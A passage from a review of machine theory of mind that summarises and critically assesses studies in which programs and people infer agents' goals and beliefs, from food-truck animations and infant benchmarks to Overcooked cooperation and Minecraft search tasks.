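Researchers have continued to use context variables. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes this form of meta-IRL as its base algorithm because it can learn from data produced by another policy. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends it to very large populations, in which an agent's reward also depends on what the others are doing. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) combines demonstrations of many earlier tasks with a few demonstrations of a new task, which the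 learner then practises. All of these methods attribute differences in behaviour to what agents want, and none of them infers false beliefs.

### Training on the simulator's record of beliefs

Some researchers extended the ToMnet's mazes. Mao and colleagues describe CogToM, a 2020 program that replaces the neural network with a psychological theory of how people learn from remembered instances. Given only a little of an agent's behaviour, it predicted which of four objects the agent would go to. Its designers also gave it a version of the Sally-Anne test.

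Doering and colleagues addressed the difficulty of editing beliefs inside a ToMnet. Their agents walk around a map with 24 destinations in six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each agent has fixed preferences among the categories and among the four places in each category, as well as a list of beliefs about which places are open.

On each trip, the agent picks a category at random, weighted by its preferences, then picks a place in that category that it believes is open and takes a nearly shortest path there. Every place is always open, so any belief that a place is closed is false. The woman in the earlier example set out for a closed café because she thought it was open. These agents instead believe that open places are closed, and the mistake shows only in the places they stop visiting.

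The network receives ten of an agent's past trips, five recent ones and the beginning of the current trip. It estimates the agent's preferences from the past trips, and the agent's beliefs from the past and recent trips together. An agent that has lately avoided a place it used to visit may believe that the place is closed. A final network then predicts the destination from only the 24 estimated preferences, the 24 estimated beliefs and a summary of the current path. A researcher can therefore edit any preference or belief and see how the prediction changes.

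The simulator labelled the 2,040 training trips by 15 agents with the agents' true preferences, beliefs and destinations, but the network received only the trips during testing. Doering and colleagues do not claim that it could have discovered the beliefs without those labels.

### Goals against an inverse planner

The researchers compared the network with an inverse planner, which estimated an agent's preferences by counting its past visits and used the Boltzmann formula to work out which destinations would explain the agent's steps. They also trained a version of the network on the same labels that predicted the destination from its internal summaries of the trips rather than from the estimated preferences and beliefs. The table shows how often each picked the right destination for familiar agents. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

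| Share of the path seen | Network with editable beliefs and preferences | Version without this restriction | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 27.2% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 47.9% | 93.1% |

Halfway along the path, many destinations are still possible, so a good estimate of the agent's preferences matters most. The network learned from thousands of trips what preferences tend to look like, while the planner had only its count of visits. By the end, the agent is standing at its destination, and the planner can rule out almost every other one because it has the map and a model of how agents move on it. The network has no map and receives no signal that the trip is over. It also averages over all the steps of the path, which dilutes the last one. Its accuracy therefore falls slightly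 at the end of the path.

The network's lead at the halfway point is small, about seven trips out of 480. With 15 new agents, whose preferences the researchers had drawn independently, the planner was ahead at that point too, by 40.4% to 36.1%. Doering and colleagues call the planner an approximate upper bound, but it knew neither the agents' true preferences nor their beliefs, and an observer that knew both would do better.

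The restriction may also reduce accuracy somewhat. In a repeat with five training runs for each network instead of three, the version without the restriction scored 25% and the version with it scored 20%. Doering and colleagues therefore recommend their design for the edits it makes possible and do not claim that it always predicts better.

### The weak belief channel

The network judged 76% of the beliefs correctly. An observer that called every place open would have been right 86% of the time, because agents believed only about 13.5% of places were closed. Doering and colleagues consider F1 more informative. It combines the share of places believed closed that the network finds with the share of its "closed" judgements that are right. If both shares were one third, F1 would be 33%. The network scored 33% on the trips used to select its final weights and 39% on the test trips.

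Doering and colleagues compare their network with an observer that calls every place open, which has an F1 of zero. An observer that calls every place closed is a better comparison. It finds all the closed places and is right 13.5% of the time, so its F1 is 24%. The network did learn something about the agents' beliefs, but less than the comparison with zero suggests.

Part of the difficulty is that the evidence is weak. If an agent goes to a certain place on one trip in ten when it believes the place is open, it will still skip the place on five trips in a row 59% of the time. If the observer initially thinks there is a 13.5% chance that the agent believes the place is closed, five trips without a visit raise that chance only to 21%.

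The researchers also tried a version with more false beliefs, in which agents believed about 30% of places were closed. F1 rose to 52%, and they conclude that the network had mainly lacked examples of closed places. But the observer that calls every place closed would now score 46%, so the network's lead over it shrank from about 15 points to about 6.5. The area under the precision-recall curve exceeded its chance level by about 16 points in both versions. Much of the improvement in F1 therefore seems to come from closed places being more common.

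When Doering and colleagues removed the belief channel and retrained the network, its accuracy in predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the preferences reduced accuracy substantially. They point out that a false belief rules out only a few of the 24 places, so it seldom changes the destination. A test of overall accuracy can therefore reveal little about whether an observer understands false beliefs, just as the children who failed the Sally-Anne test would have passed if Anne had not moved the marble.

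### Editing beliefs and desires

The researchers tested the belief channel more directly by editing it when the agent was halfway along a path. They changed the network's estimate of the agent's beliefs to show its actual destination as closed and the other three places in the category as open. They changed nothing else, and used only trips to one of the agent's three favourite places. On average, the predicted probability of the original destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 points for new ones. The combined probability of the other three places rose by about half a percentage point.

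These changes are in the right direction but far too small. An agent in this simulator never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so a network that had learned the rule would have reduced the probability to zero. The network's own belief estimates were unreliable during training, so it probably learned to give them little weight.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The fall was highly significant for both groups when the researchers counted each trip separately, but the trips came from only 15 agents in each group, and trips by the same agent are not independent. When the researchers averaged each agent's results first, the fall was no longer clearly significant for familiar agents (p = 0.052). It remained significant for new agents (p = 0.0006), but the rise for the other three places was not significant for either group.

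Edits to desires had much larger effects. Replacing an agent's estimated preferences with those typical of another category, such as food for an agent on its way to class, raised the predicted probability of going somewhere in the new category by about 15 points for familiar agents. Artificial preferences that included only the new category raised it by 34 points. The effects were nearly as large for new agents. The comparison with beliefs is somewhat unfair, because a desire edit replaces all 24 preferences and a belief edit mostly changes a single number, but the preferences clearly control the prediction in a way that the beliefs do not.

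In a stricter test, the researchers made the same change to the agent in the simulator, let it choose again, and compared its choice with the edited network's predictions. In the original version, with few false beliefs, the network's top prediction matched the agent's choice 8% to 10% of the time for both desire and belief edits. The agent's choice was among the network's top five predictions 33% to 37% of the time, against 21% for five random guesses. With more false beliefs, the top prediction was right about 20% of the time after desire edits but only 6% to 8% after belief edits. In the original version, the belief edits in this test raised the probability of the old destination by 0.1 to 0.2 points rather than reducing it.

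### An observer that is part of the team

In the experiments described so far, the observer only watched. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) made it one of two cooks in a simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked. The cooks put onions in pots, wait for the soup and serve it. A counter between them makes it hard for either to do everything alone.

The researchers defined seven kinds of agent by their reward functions. For example, a "cook" earns points for filling pots, a "server" for delivering soup, and a "follower" for staying close to its partner, which often puts it in the partner's way. They trained agents together in each of the 21 possible pairs of different kinds and recorded 1,000 episodes of each pair.

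A network modelled on the ToMnet learned from these recordings to predict a teammate's next action and whether the teammate liked, disliked or was indifferent to each feature in its reward function. The simulator supplied the correct answers for training. A second network, a diffusion model, used the first network's summaries of the teammate to plan for both cooks. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a plausible sequence of events. The agent replanned whenever events departed too far from its plan.

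When the agent had four past episodes with the same kind of teammate to learn from, the pair served an average of 1.2 soups per episode. The average was 0.7 when the planner knew only its own role, and 2.1 for two agents that had trained together. Without past episodes, the agent had to learn about its teammate during the first half of the current one, and the team served 0.6 soups, slightly fewer than when the planner knew only its own role.

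Failure to identify the teammate does not fully explain this result, because the average probability that the network assigned to the teammate's true profile still rose to 0.89 without past episodes. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the problem came from training, in which both networks always had four past episodes. The original ToMnet's training included agents with no past episodes.

### How new the test agents were

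The studies differ in what their networks could learn from, and in what they mean by a new agent or task.

| Study | Agents | World | Information used in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Planning programs | Maps with game figures; simulated houses | Demonstrations grouped by task | Goals, some figures, some houses |
| Yu and colleagues | Programs trained by reinforcement learning | Simulated physics | Unlabelled demonstrations | Goal positions, except for the ant; a moved barrier and disabled legs |
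| Doering and colleagues | Programs that choose a destination from preferences and beliefs | A map with 24 places | Trips with true preferences, beliefs and destinations | Preferences; combinations of beliefs |
| Sequeira and colleagues | Programs trained in pairs | A simulated kitchen | Episodes with the true signs of reward weights | Episodes, but not the teammates |

The "unknown" teammates in the kitchen were the same programs that had produced the training data, but the agent started with no record of them. Doering and colleagues went further by testing two new combinations of false beliefs, each with five closed places. Halfway along the path in these tests, the network was right 34% of the time for familiar agents and 38% for new ones, about as often as before. However, agents in training had at some point believed eight of those ten places were closed, so the network mostly faced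 familiar false beliefs in new combinations.

Even the agents with new preferences chose their destinations by the same rule as the training agents and took nearly the shortest paths. The demonstrators in the two meta-IRL studies also pursued their rewards competently. Shah and colleagues had shown how much worse inference can get when an agent is short-sighted or overconfident, but none of these later studies trained an observer on one way of making decisions and tested it on another. Their results therefore do not show how well the observers would do with an agent that decides differently, such as a walker who takes a longer route because it is prettier.

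## People judging simulated agents

People who see someone take the longer, prettier route can often guess why, without having trained on similar walkers. Researchers therefore also show people an animated agent, ask them what it wants, believes or will do next, and compare their answers with a program's.

### Lunch on campus

In Baker and colleagues' best-known experiment, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

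The simulated agent seems to have been hoping for the Mexican truck, which appears nowhere in the animation. Participants rated Mexican as the agent's favourite, followed by Korean and then Lebanese. They also judged that the agent had set out falsely believing that the Mexican truck was probably behind the building.

Sixteen people watched 78 animations of this kind, in which the student was a small coloured triangle. They used seven-point scales to rate how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The display marked the area he could see, so participants did not have to work out his field of view.

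Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of four models. The full model used Bayesian inverse planning to infer both desires and beliefs. One simplified version assumed that the student knew where every truck was, and another assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked. The fourth model predicted the ratings from the student's movements towards each spot, without representing his mental states, using ten weights fitted to other ratings from the same experiment.

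In a further experiment, 176 people recruited online had to infer from still pictures of an agent's path which of three food carts was where. One cart stood in the north of a building, one in the west and one in the east, but only the agent could see which was A, B or C. Participants knew that the agent liked A best and C least, and that A and B might be closed. In one picture, the agent sees the north cart, walks on until it can see the west one, then returns to the north. If A had been open in the north, the agent would have stopped there. If the west cart had been C, the agent would have gone on to look for A in the east. So A must be in the west and closed, with B in the north and C in the east, and participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement.

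The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | The student's desires | The student's beliefs | Where the carts were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
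| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes the student knows everything can only assign him true beliefs, just as the sixteen children assigned a true belief to Sally. Its predictions have a correlation of about zero with the participants' ratings of the student's beliefs, so the participants were not just reporting where the trucks were.

A rule based on movement cues, with no desires, beliefs or planning, predicted the belief ratings almost exactly as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that the rule did much worse on desires and on the carts, and that it needed new weights for each experiment, including 48 for the carts. They also point out that its belief predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside either. This fault barely lowers the correlation, because two clusters in roughly the right places are enough to make it high. The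 three columns together favour the full model, but the belief ratings alone would not show that people reason by inverting a plan.

The high correlation for desires also rests on fewer distinct cases than there were animations. Baker and colleagues sorted the animations into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. After they controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had no measurable relation to the desire ratings and a modest relation to the belief ratings. People's belief ratings varied with details such as how far the student had to walk before he could see the far spot.

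In 2011, Baker and colleagues reported correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. These probably came from the same experiment as the 2017 results, since both papers describe 17 participants, 6 women and 11 men, one of whom the researchers excluded because he had misunderstood the instructions. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 animations that showed a complete path. It kept animations in which the student took a needlessly long route around the building, and these produced most of the model's largest errors. The 2017 analysis left out all five animations with such a detour, because no desire or belief available to the model could explain them. Its correlations therefore don't cover people's judgments of an agent that isn't behaving sensibly by the model's standards.

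Beliefs are harder to judge than desires, and the 2011 paper suggests this is because actions show them less directly. When a thirsty woman reaches for a glass, the movement shows that she wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in the glass.

### What agreement with people shows

The triangle had no actual desires or beliefs for anyone to infer correctly, because the researchers produced its paths by combining starting points, routes, building layouts and truck positions. The correlations show that the model's inferences are similar to people's, but not that either would be right about a real student.

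The model's predictions agree with the average of 16 people's ratings. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each person, so the model might predict any one person's ratings considerably less well. The researchers also chose β to fit the participants' ratings, so it describes how consistently the participants seemed to expect the student to act, which may differ from how consistently students do act.

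Baker and colleagues think people may well be right in cases like this one. Walking to food is an ancient problem that humans probably plan for efficiently and expect others to plan for efficiently too. But people could expect the same efficiency in situations where others plan badly. Observers might then conclude that the graduate student who missed a deadline did not much care about it, and a model that matched their judgments perfectly would make the same mistake.

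### An observer that works from memory

When the agent is a working program, researchers can score human observers for accuracy as well as agreement. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) ran such an experiment in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, with CogToM, the memory-based observer they had introduced a year earlier.

Each memory records a situation, an action and how well things turned out. How easily the observer recalls a memory depends on its activation:

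activation = ln Σ (time since each occurrence)^(−d) + noise

With d at 0.5, an occurrence one step ago adds 1 to the sum, one four steps ago adds 0.5, and one a hundred steps ago adds 0.1. Recent and frequent experiences are therefore the easiest to recall. A Boltzmann formula turns the activations into probabilities of recall. The value of an action is the average of its remembered outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the observer has an 80% chance of recalling an outcome worth 1 and a 20% chance of recalling one worth 0, the action is worth 0.8.

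The agents had learned by trial and error to reach one of four objects in an 11-by-11 gridworld. The observer inferred each agent's preferred object from what the agent had consumed before, then predicted its first step and final object in a new gridworld. Chance accuracy was 25% for both. When the preferred object was at most one step farther away than the nearest alternative, the observer correctly predicted 55% of first steps and 60% of final objects. When the preferred object was at least four steps farther away, accuracy fell to 34% and 35%.

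Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave the task to 198 people, who watched 20 episodes and made predictions in six new gridworlds. People also did better in the easy gridworlds than in the hard ones, and their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of difficulty. The researchers had left the observer's parameters at standard values from earlier work rather than adjusting them to match people's accuracy.

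The match is still rather loose. A test can miss a real difference, and two observers can have the same average accuracy while making different mistakes. The program had also learned from 500 episodes, while people saw 20. However, people could see the whole gridworld, and the program learned about it only through the agent's moves.

Some answers were marked wrong because of the agents' mistakes. In the hard gridworlds, agents were more likely to end up at a nearby object they did not prefer, and the scoring was based on the object they reached. A person who correctly inferred that an agent wanted the blue object would lose the point if the agent stopped at the green one.

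The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, other people's thoughts about thoughts, and taking another person's point of view. None of these scores correlated significantly with their accuracy in the gridworlds, perhaps because each measure had only a few questions or because predicting these agents did not require thinking about false beliefs. In *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, Nguyen and Gonzalez had reported that their observer could pass a version of the Sally-Anne test, but the comparison with people covered only predictions of the agents' first steps and final objects.

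### Tests borrowed from infant research

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers can study their expectations without asking for ratings. In a 1998 experiment, Woodward showed infants a hand repeatedly reaching for a ball on one side, with a bear on the other. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached for the bear, on the same side as before, than when it reached for the ball on the other side. They seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy.

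*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned experiments of this kind into a test for both infants and machines. The observer first watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a gridworld, then sees an expected and an unexpected outcome. The unexpected outcome usually looks more like the earlier videos, so an observer that only compares images will tend to be more surprised by the expected one.

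A program's surprise can be measured, for example, by its largest prediction error during the video. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which its surprise is greater for the unexpected video, so guessing gives 50%. All 28,000 training episodes have expected outcomes, and the test combines their elements in new ways. For instance, in some training episodes an agent chooses between two objects right beside it, and in others it travels to a single distant object. The agent travels to one of two distant objects only in the test.

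Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks modeled on the ToMnet. On Woodward's problem, one scored 26%, well below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place. The other two scored about 48%, mostly predicting that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning instead. Its observer estimates each agent's preferences and β, and updates both estimates after every video. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of two objects a weight of 1, and an agent then chooses the blue one eight times. The probability that the agent will choose blue again is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. For a new agent, the probability is 50%. An agent that has wandered for eight videos gets a low β, so the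 observer assigns a higher probability to its wandering again.

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the tasks to 58 eleven-month-olds over video calls. The table compares the infants' results with the programs' scores.

| What the observer should expect | Did infants look longer at the unexpected outcome? | Three neural networks (2021) | Inverse planning (2022) |
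|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wants an object, not a place | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Another agent may want something else | No clear difference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
| An agent may choose another object if its favourite is out of reach | No clear difference | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An efficient agent will go on taking short paths | Yes | 93–100% | 95–97% |
| An inefficient agent may go on taking long paths | No clear difference | 50–74% | 96.6% |
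| An agent fetches a key only when it needs one | No clear difference | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The infants showed the expected surprise on only two of the six tasks. Both results agree with the same researchers' earlier experiment on 26 infants, though the evidence on objects and places was only just significant in the larger group (p = 0.049). Inverse planning therefore met the benchmark designers' expectations for an observer but did not match the responses of eleven-month-olds.

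The two kinds of result aren't directly comparable, because a program's score is based on how many pairs it orders correctly, while the infants' result is a difference in average looking time. Infants may also have the ability being tested even if their looking times don't differ. Stojnić and colleagues note that infants had never handled a key like the one in the videos, and that in the task with two agents, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, so it may have drawn their attention.

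The networks did not resemble the infants either. Stojnić and colleagues put the networks' surprise and the infants' looking time on a common scale. The average distance between each network and the infants ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. An imaginary observer equally surprised by everything was closer to the infants, at 0.14. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold later found a closer match with a video transformer, a more recent kind of neural network, although it still made errors.

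The high scores for inverse planning depend on the researchers having given the program the exact position of everything in the gridworld, the rules for barriers and keys, and the assumption that agents want objects. The networks had to learn all of this from images alone or from images and movements. BIB can't test IRL methods that learn by acting in the agent's world, such as the one by Yu and colleagues, because it only lets an observer watch.

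### Adults as the standard

AGENT, the benchmark that exposed a shortcut in the extended ToMnet, is based on similar infant research. Shu and colleagues checked it with adults, however. Its 3D figures jump over walls, climb ramps and cross bridges. In one type of trial, a figure jumps while a screen partly hides it. The screen then falls to reveal either a wall, which explains the jump, or something that makes the jump look pointless.

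Three hundred people rated how surprising the videos were, with ten people rating each trial. The average rating was always higher for the surprising video than for the expected one. Individual people rated the surprising video higher 91% of the time. After training on every type of trial, the extended ToMnet scored 90% and the inverse planner 96%.

The network was about as good as a person by that measure, but it did poorly on different types of trial. Across the types, its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.06 with human accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the inverse planner. The planner was weak on trials with a small wall because it had learned the wrong cost for jumping, so it sometimes predicted that a figure would walk round a wall that the figure jumped over.

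Neither benchmark includes false beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues say that BIB covers only the part of theory of mind concerned with intentions, and they propose a test of perceptions and beliefs as the next step.

### Hypotheses from a language model

The inverse planners in these experiments needed a person to write down in advance every goal and belief the agent might have. That is possible with three food trucks, but an ordinary kitchen contains hundreds of things that someone might want or be wrong about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that building such a model takes more work as the world becomes more realistic.

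AutoToM, a program from 2025, uses a language model for much of this work. The model reads a description of what happened and a question about the agent, then proposes which mental states matter and a few possibilities for each. It also estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each possibility. The program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is still too uncertain, it adds another mental state or looks further back in time, and repeats the calculation.

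One use for such a program is answering MMToM-QA, a set of questions about the goals and beliefs of a person searching for things in a simulated home. Suppose a woman opens a fridge that contains milk but no wine, looks inside and closes it. The language model might generate two possible goals, getting milk and getting wine, and assign a 5% probability to her closing the fridge empty-handed if she wants milk and 90% if she wants wine. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants wine is now 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%.

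Bayes' rule guarantees only that the program combines these numbers correctly. If the woman had opened the fridge to check whether the light worked, and the language model had not proposed that explanation, the explanation's probability would stay at zero whatever the later evidence, unless the program added it. The estimates also replace the planner, so the answer depends on how well the language model predicts what people do in front of a fridge.

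## People and animals acting in virtual worlds

A person playing a computer game makes real decisions in a simulated world. The software can record every move and everything on the player's screen, so researchers can compare an observer's predictions with what the player did next. Because the software can't record what the player wanted or believed, many researchers settle for predicting actions, and those who study beliefs need proxy labels.

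### Predicting people with programs

AutoToM uses a language model to propose mental states that might explain an agent's behaviour. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to propose computer programs instead. Its method, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), gives the language model a record of what an agent saw and did, and the model writes many short Python programs that might have produced the agent's actions. One program might make the agent walk left until it hits a wall and then walk right, while another might make it look for a green block and carry the block to a corner.

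ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. Each program picks one action in every situation, and ROTE assumes that the agent takes this action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes one of the other actions at random. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, the program's choice has probability 0.9 and each other action has probability 0.02. Each wrong prediction therefore cuts a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. ROTE can also replace unlikely programs with newly written ones. It predicts the next action by averaging the predictions of the most probable programs according to their weights.

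Writing the programs takes time, but running them is fast, so ROTE can predict many steps ahead with little computation, whereas AutoToM has to call its language model again at every step. The same programs can also predict an agent's actions in a new environment. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a different gridworld after 20 steps, ROTE predicted its next ten actions better than the other methods did, without writing new code.

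The researchers tested ROTE on people in a 10-by-10 gridworld with walls and coloured blocks. They wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or bringing two blue blocks together. Without seeing the code, ten people then acted out their own interpretation of each script for 30 moves. Another 25 people watched 20 moves by one of these players and predicted the next five.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted actions over about ten steps, using whichever of three language models suited it best. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

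| Method | Agent is a program following the script | Agent is a person acting out the script |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Asking a language model directly | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning, in which a neural network, here similar in design to the ToMnet, learns to imitate an agent's actions. ROTE predicted a player's next move about as accurately as human predictors did, even though the humans had first watched three other trajectories and ROTE had not.

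ROTE and people were better at predicting different kinds of behaviour, which the average doesn't show. ROTE did better on some repetitive scripts, such as moving in an L-shape, while people did much better on goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People also did better on the clockwise patrol, even though it is a repetitive script.

The comparison with AutoToM is less informative than it looks. AutoToM's accuracy was zero with two of the three language models, far below guessing, which suggests it was not producing usable answers. All three models were small (8 to 16 billion parameters). Jha and colleagues also did not test an inverse planner with a hand-written list of goals, the kind of observer that did best on the infant benchmarks.

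The researchers had asked the players to behave like short programs rather than pursue goals of their own. This should favour ROTE, which looks for short programs, but its lead over random guessing fell from 35 percentage points to 16 when people replaced the programs. The gridworld and the scripts were the same, so the drop must come from how people carried out the scripts, including their mistakes and their different readings of the instructions.

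### Routines and changes of belief

Jha and colleagues argue that much everyday behaviour is routine. When someone waits at a crossing, we can predict that they will walk when the light turns green without knowing where they are going or what they believe about the city. If such cases are typical, inferring a reward function and planning with it, as IRL does, is often unnecessary and can introduce errors if the assumed planner is wrong. A meta-learned observer may also not need to train on thousands of agents if a language model has already learned the common routines.

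However, knowing someone's routine isn't enough to predict what they will do when a belief changes. The woman's morning walks to the café fit the program "turn left at the gate and walk three streets", but they also fit "go to the nearest café that you think is open". Both programs predict every step she has taken, so by Bayes' rule her walks don't change their relative odds, and a preference for short programs favours the first.

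If the café closes and she doesn't know, both programs correctly predict that she will turn left. The routine passes this false-belief test because it ignores the state of the café. But if she reads the notice on the door, only the second program predicts that she will go to the other café the next day. An observer that has learned only her routine can't tell which news would change her plans.

ROTE could in principle represent her belief. Its programs can have internal states that change with what the agent sees, so a program could store whether the café was open when she last passed it. Jha and colleagues point out that if a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways, inferring such a program means inferring a belief. They acknowledge that they tested only how well ROTE predicts actions, and that others still need to check whether the programs match how people reason about minds.

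Their gridworld could not provide that test because the players saw all of it. The researchers also tried ROTE in a simulated home that agents saw only in part, but these agents were language models. ROTE predicted which of 19 tools an agent would use next with 54% accuracy. It was less accurate there when it had to write the programs as a fixed set of states and transitions, and the researchers suggest that inverse planning might suit such situations better.

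In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared ways for an autonomous car to anticipate a human driver. According to Langley and colleagues, inferring the driver's goals worked better in this comparison than predicting actions directly, but only while data were scarce.

Swamy and colleagues considered an optimistic case, in which the car's theory of the driver is ideal, and several cases in which its assumptions are wrong. The optimistic case requires a simulated driver, since nobody has an exact model of how a real driver makes decisions. It can therefore show how much less data the car needs when its theory is correct, but not whether our theories of real drivers are good enough to reduce the amount of data needed.

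### Cooking with people

An agent that works with someone needs to anticipate their actions, even if it never explicitly models their mind. The game Overcooked has become the usual test of this. Two cooks share a small gridworld kitchen, fill pots with ingredients and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues first trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well with their copies but badly with anyone else, because they had settled on arbitrary habits. In one ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected everyone to circle in the same direction. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person stepped aside.

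The researchers also trained an agent alongside a simple imitation of a human player, learned from recordings of people cooking together. They then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher overall, doing better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

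Its advantage had been larger in simulation, where a second imitation of human play took the place of the real person. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The imitation could not do this because it formed no expectations about the agent, so the simulated test exaggerated the benefit.

They considered another explanation for the benefit. The imitation of human play was somewhat random, so the agent may have learned to handle more situations without learning anything specific to people. They thought this unlikely, but accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might work as well as training with human data.

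Later results suggest that training without human data can work better. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents by self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to play a cooking game with all 96 saved versions, a method they call fictitious co-play. In games with 114 people, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

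The agent and a simulated person delivered 10.6 soups per episode on average when the agent had trained with unskilled partners as well as fully trained ones, but only 4.7 when it had trained with fully trained partners alone. As with the ToMnet, the training population doesn't need to contain people, as long as it covers the relevant ways they behave.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who prefers cooking with tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but they had all been learning to earn the same reward, so the agent had little reason to learn about preferences. An agent can therefore coordinate well with most people without being able to infer their goals.

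Agents trained in one kitchen also failed in others. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried the fictitious co-play agent in 100 new kitchens, and it scored zero in all of them. They returned to self-play but changed the kitchen constantly, so that no fixed habit would work for long. Carroll and colleagues had suggested this experiment six years earlier. In a study with 80 people, the resulting agent played in kitchens that were new to it and scored higher than a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in them. It scored lower than the best specialised method but collided with people less often, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

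Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people, it scored higher than five other methods, including the two just described. The researchers could use the agent's internal activity to predict an artificial partner's movements well above chance and to estimate the partner's skill. They did not test whether that activity also represented the partner's goals or beliefs.

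*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tested agents with 40 people. The agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the researchers attribute to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

### Labelling what players believe

Both cooks in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so neither can be wrong about where the onions are. Researchers interested in false beliefs have used the video game Minecraft, in which players see only what is in front of them. In several studies, the players search a damaged building for injured people.

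The simplest way to label a player's beliefs is to calculate them from what the player has seen. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, did this with 75 recorded missions. For each position in the building, their program assigns a probability to every type of block, including victims. It is certain about whatever the player currently sees. At each time step, about half a second, it then lets each probability b fade:

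b → (b + 0.01) / (1 + 0.01K)

Here K is the number of block types. With ten types, the calculation would make a player only 52% sure of a victim's position four seconds after looking away. Most people would probably remember for longer. The study did not compare the calculated beliefs with anything the players reported, so it could not have detected such an error.

Oguntola and colleagues used these beliefs to predict which room or victim a player would go to next, with where the player actually went as the label. A neural network was right 73% of the time, and 84% when they trained it to organise its internal activity around ten concepts, such as "critical victim in view".

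Three of the concepts described what the player knew. The experimenters had not told some players that a beep meant a victim was nearby, or that critical victims were worth more points. When the researchers left out these three concepts, accuracy fell to 69%. This suggests that information about a player's knowledge helps predict where they will go, although the test covered only about 15 missions. The experimenters supplied that information for the training data, so the study doesn't show that the network could have discovered it on its own.

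Another option is to ask observers. In *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (2020), 50 online observers watched recordings of players and chose the players' beliefs and intentions from menus. Like people's judgments of animated agents, these labels show only what observers think.

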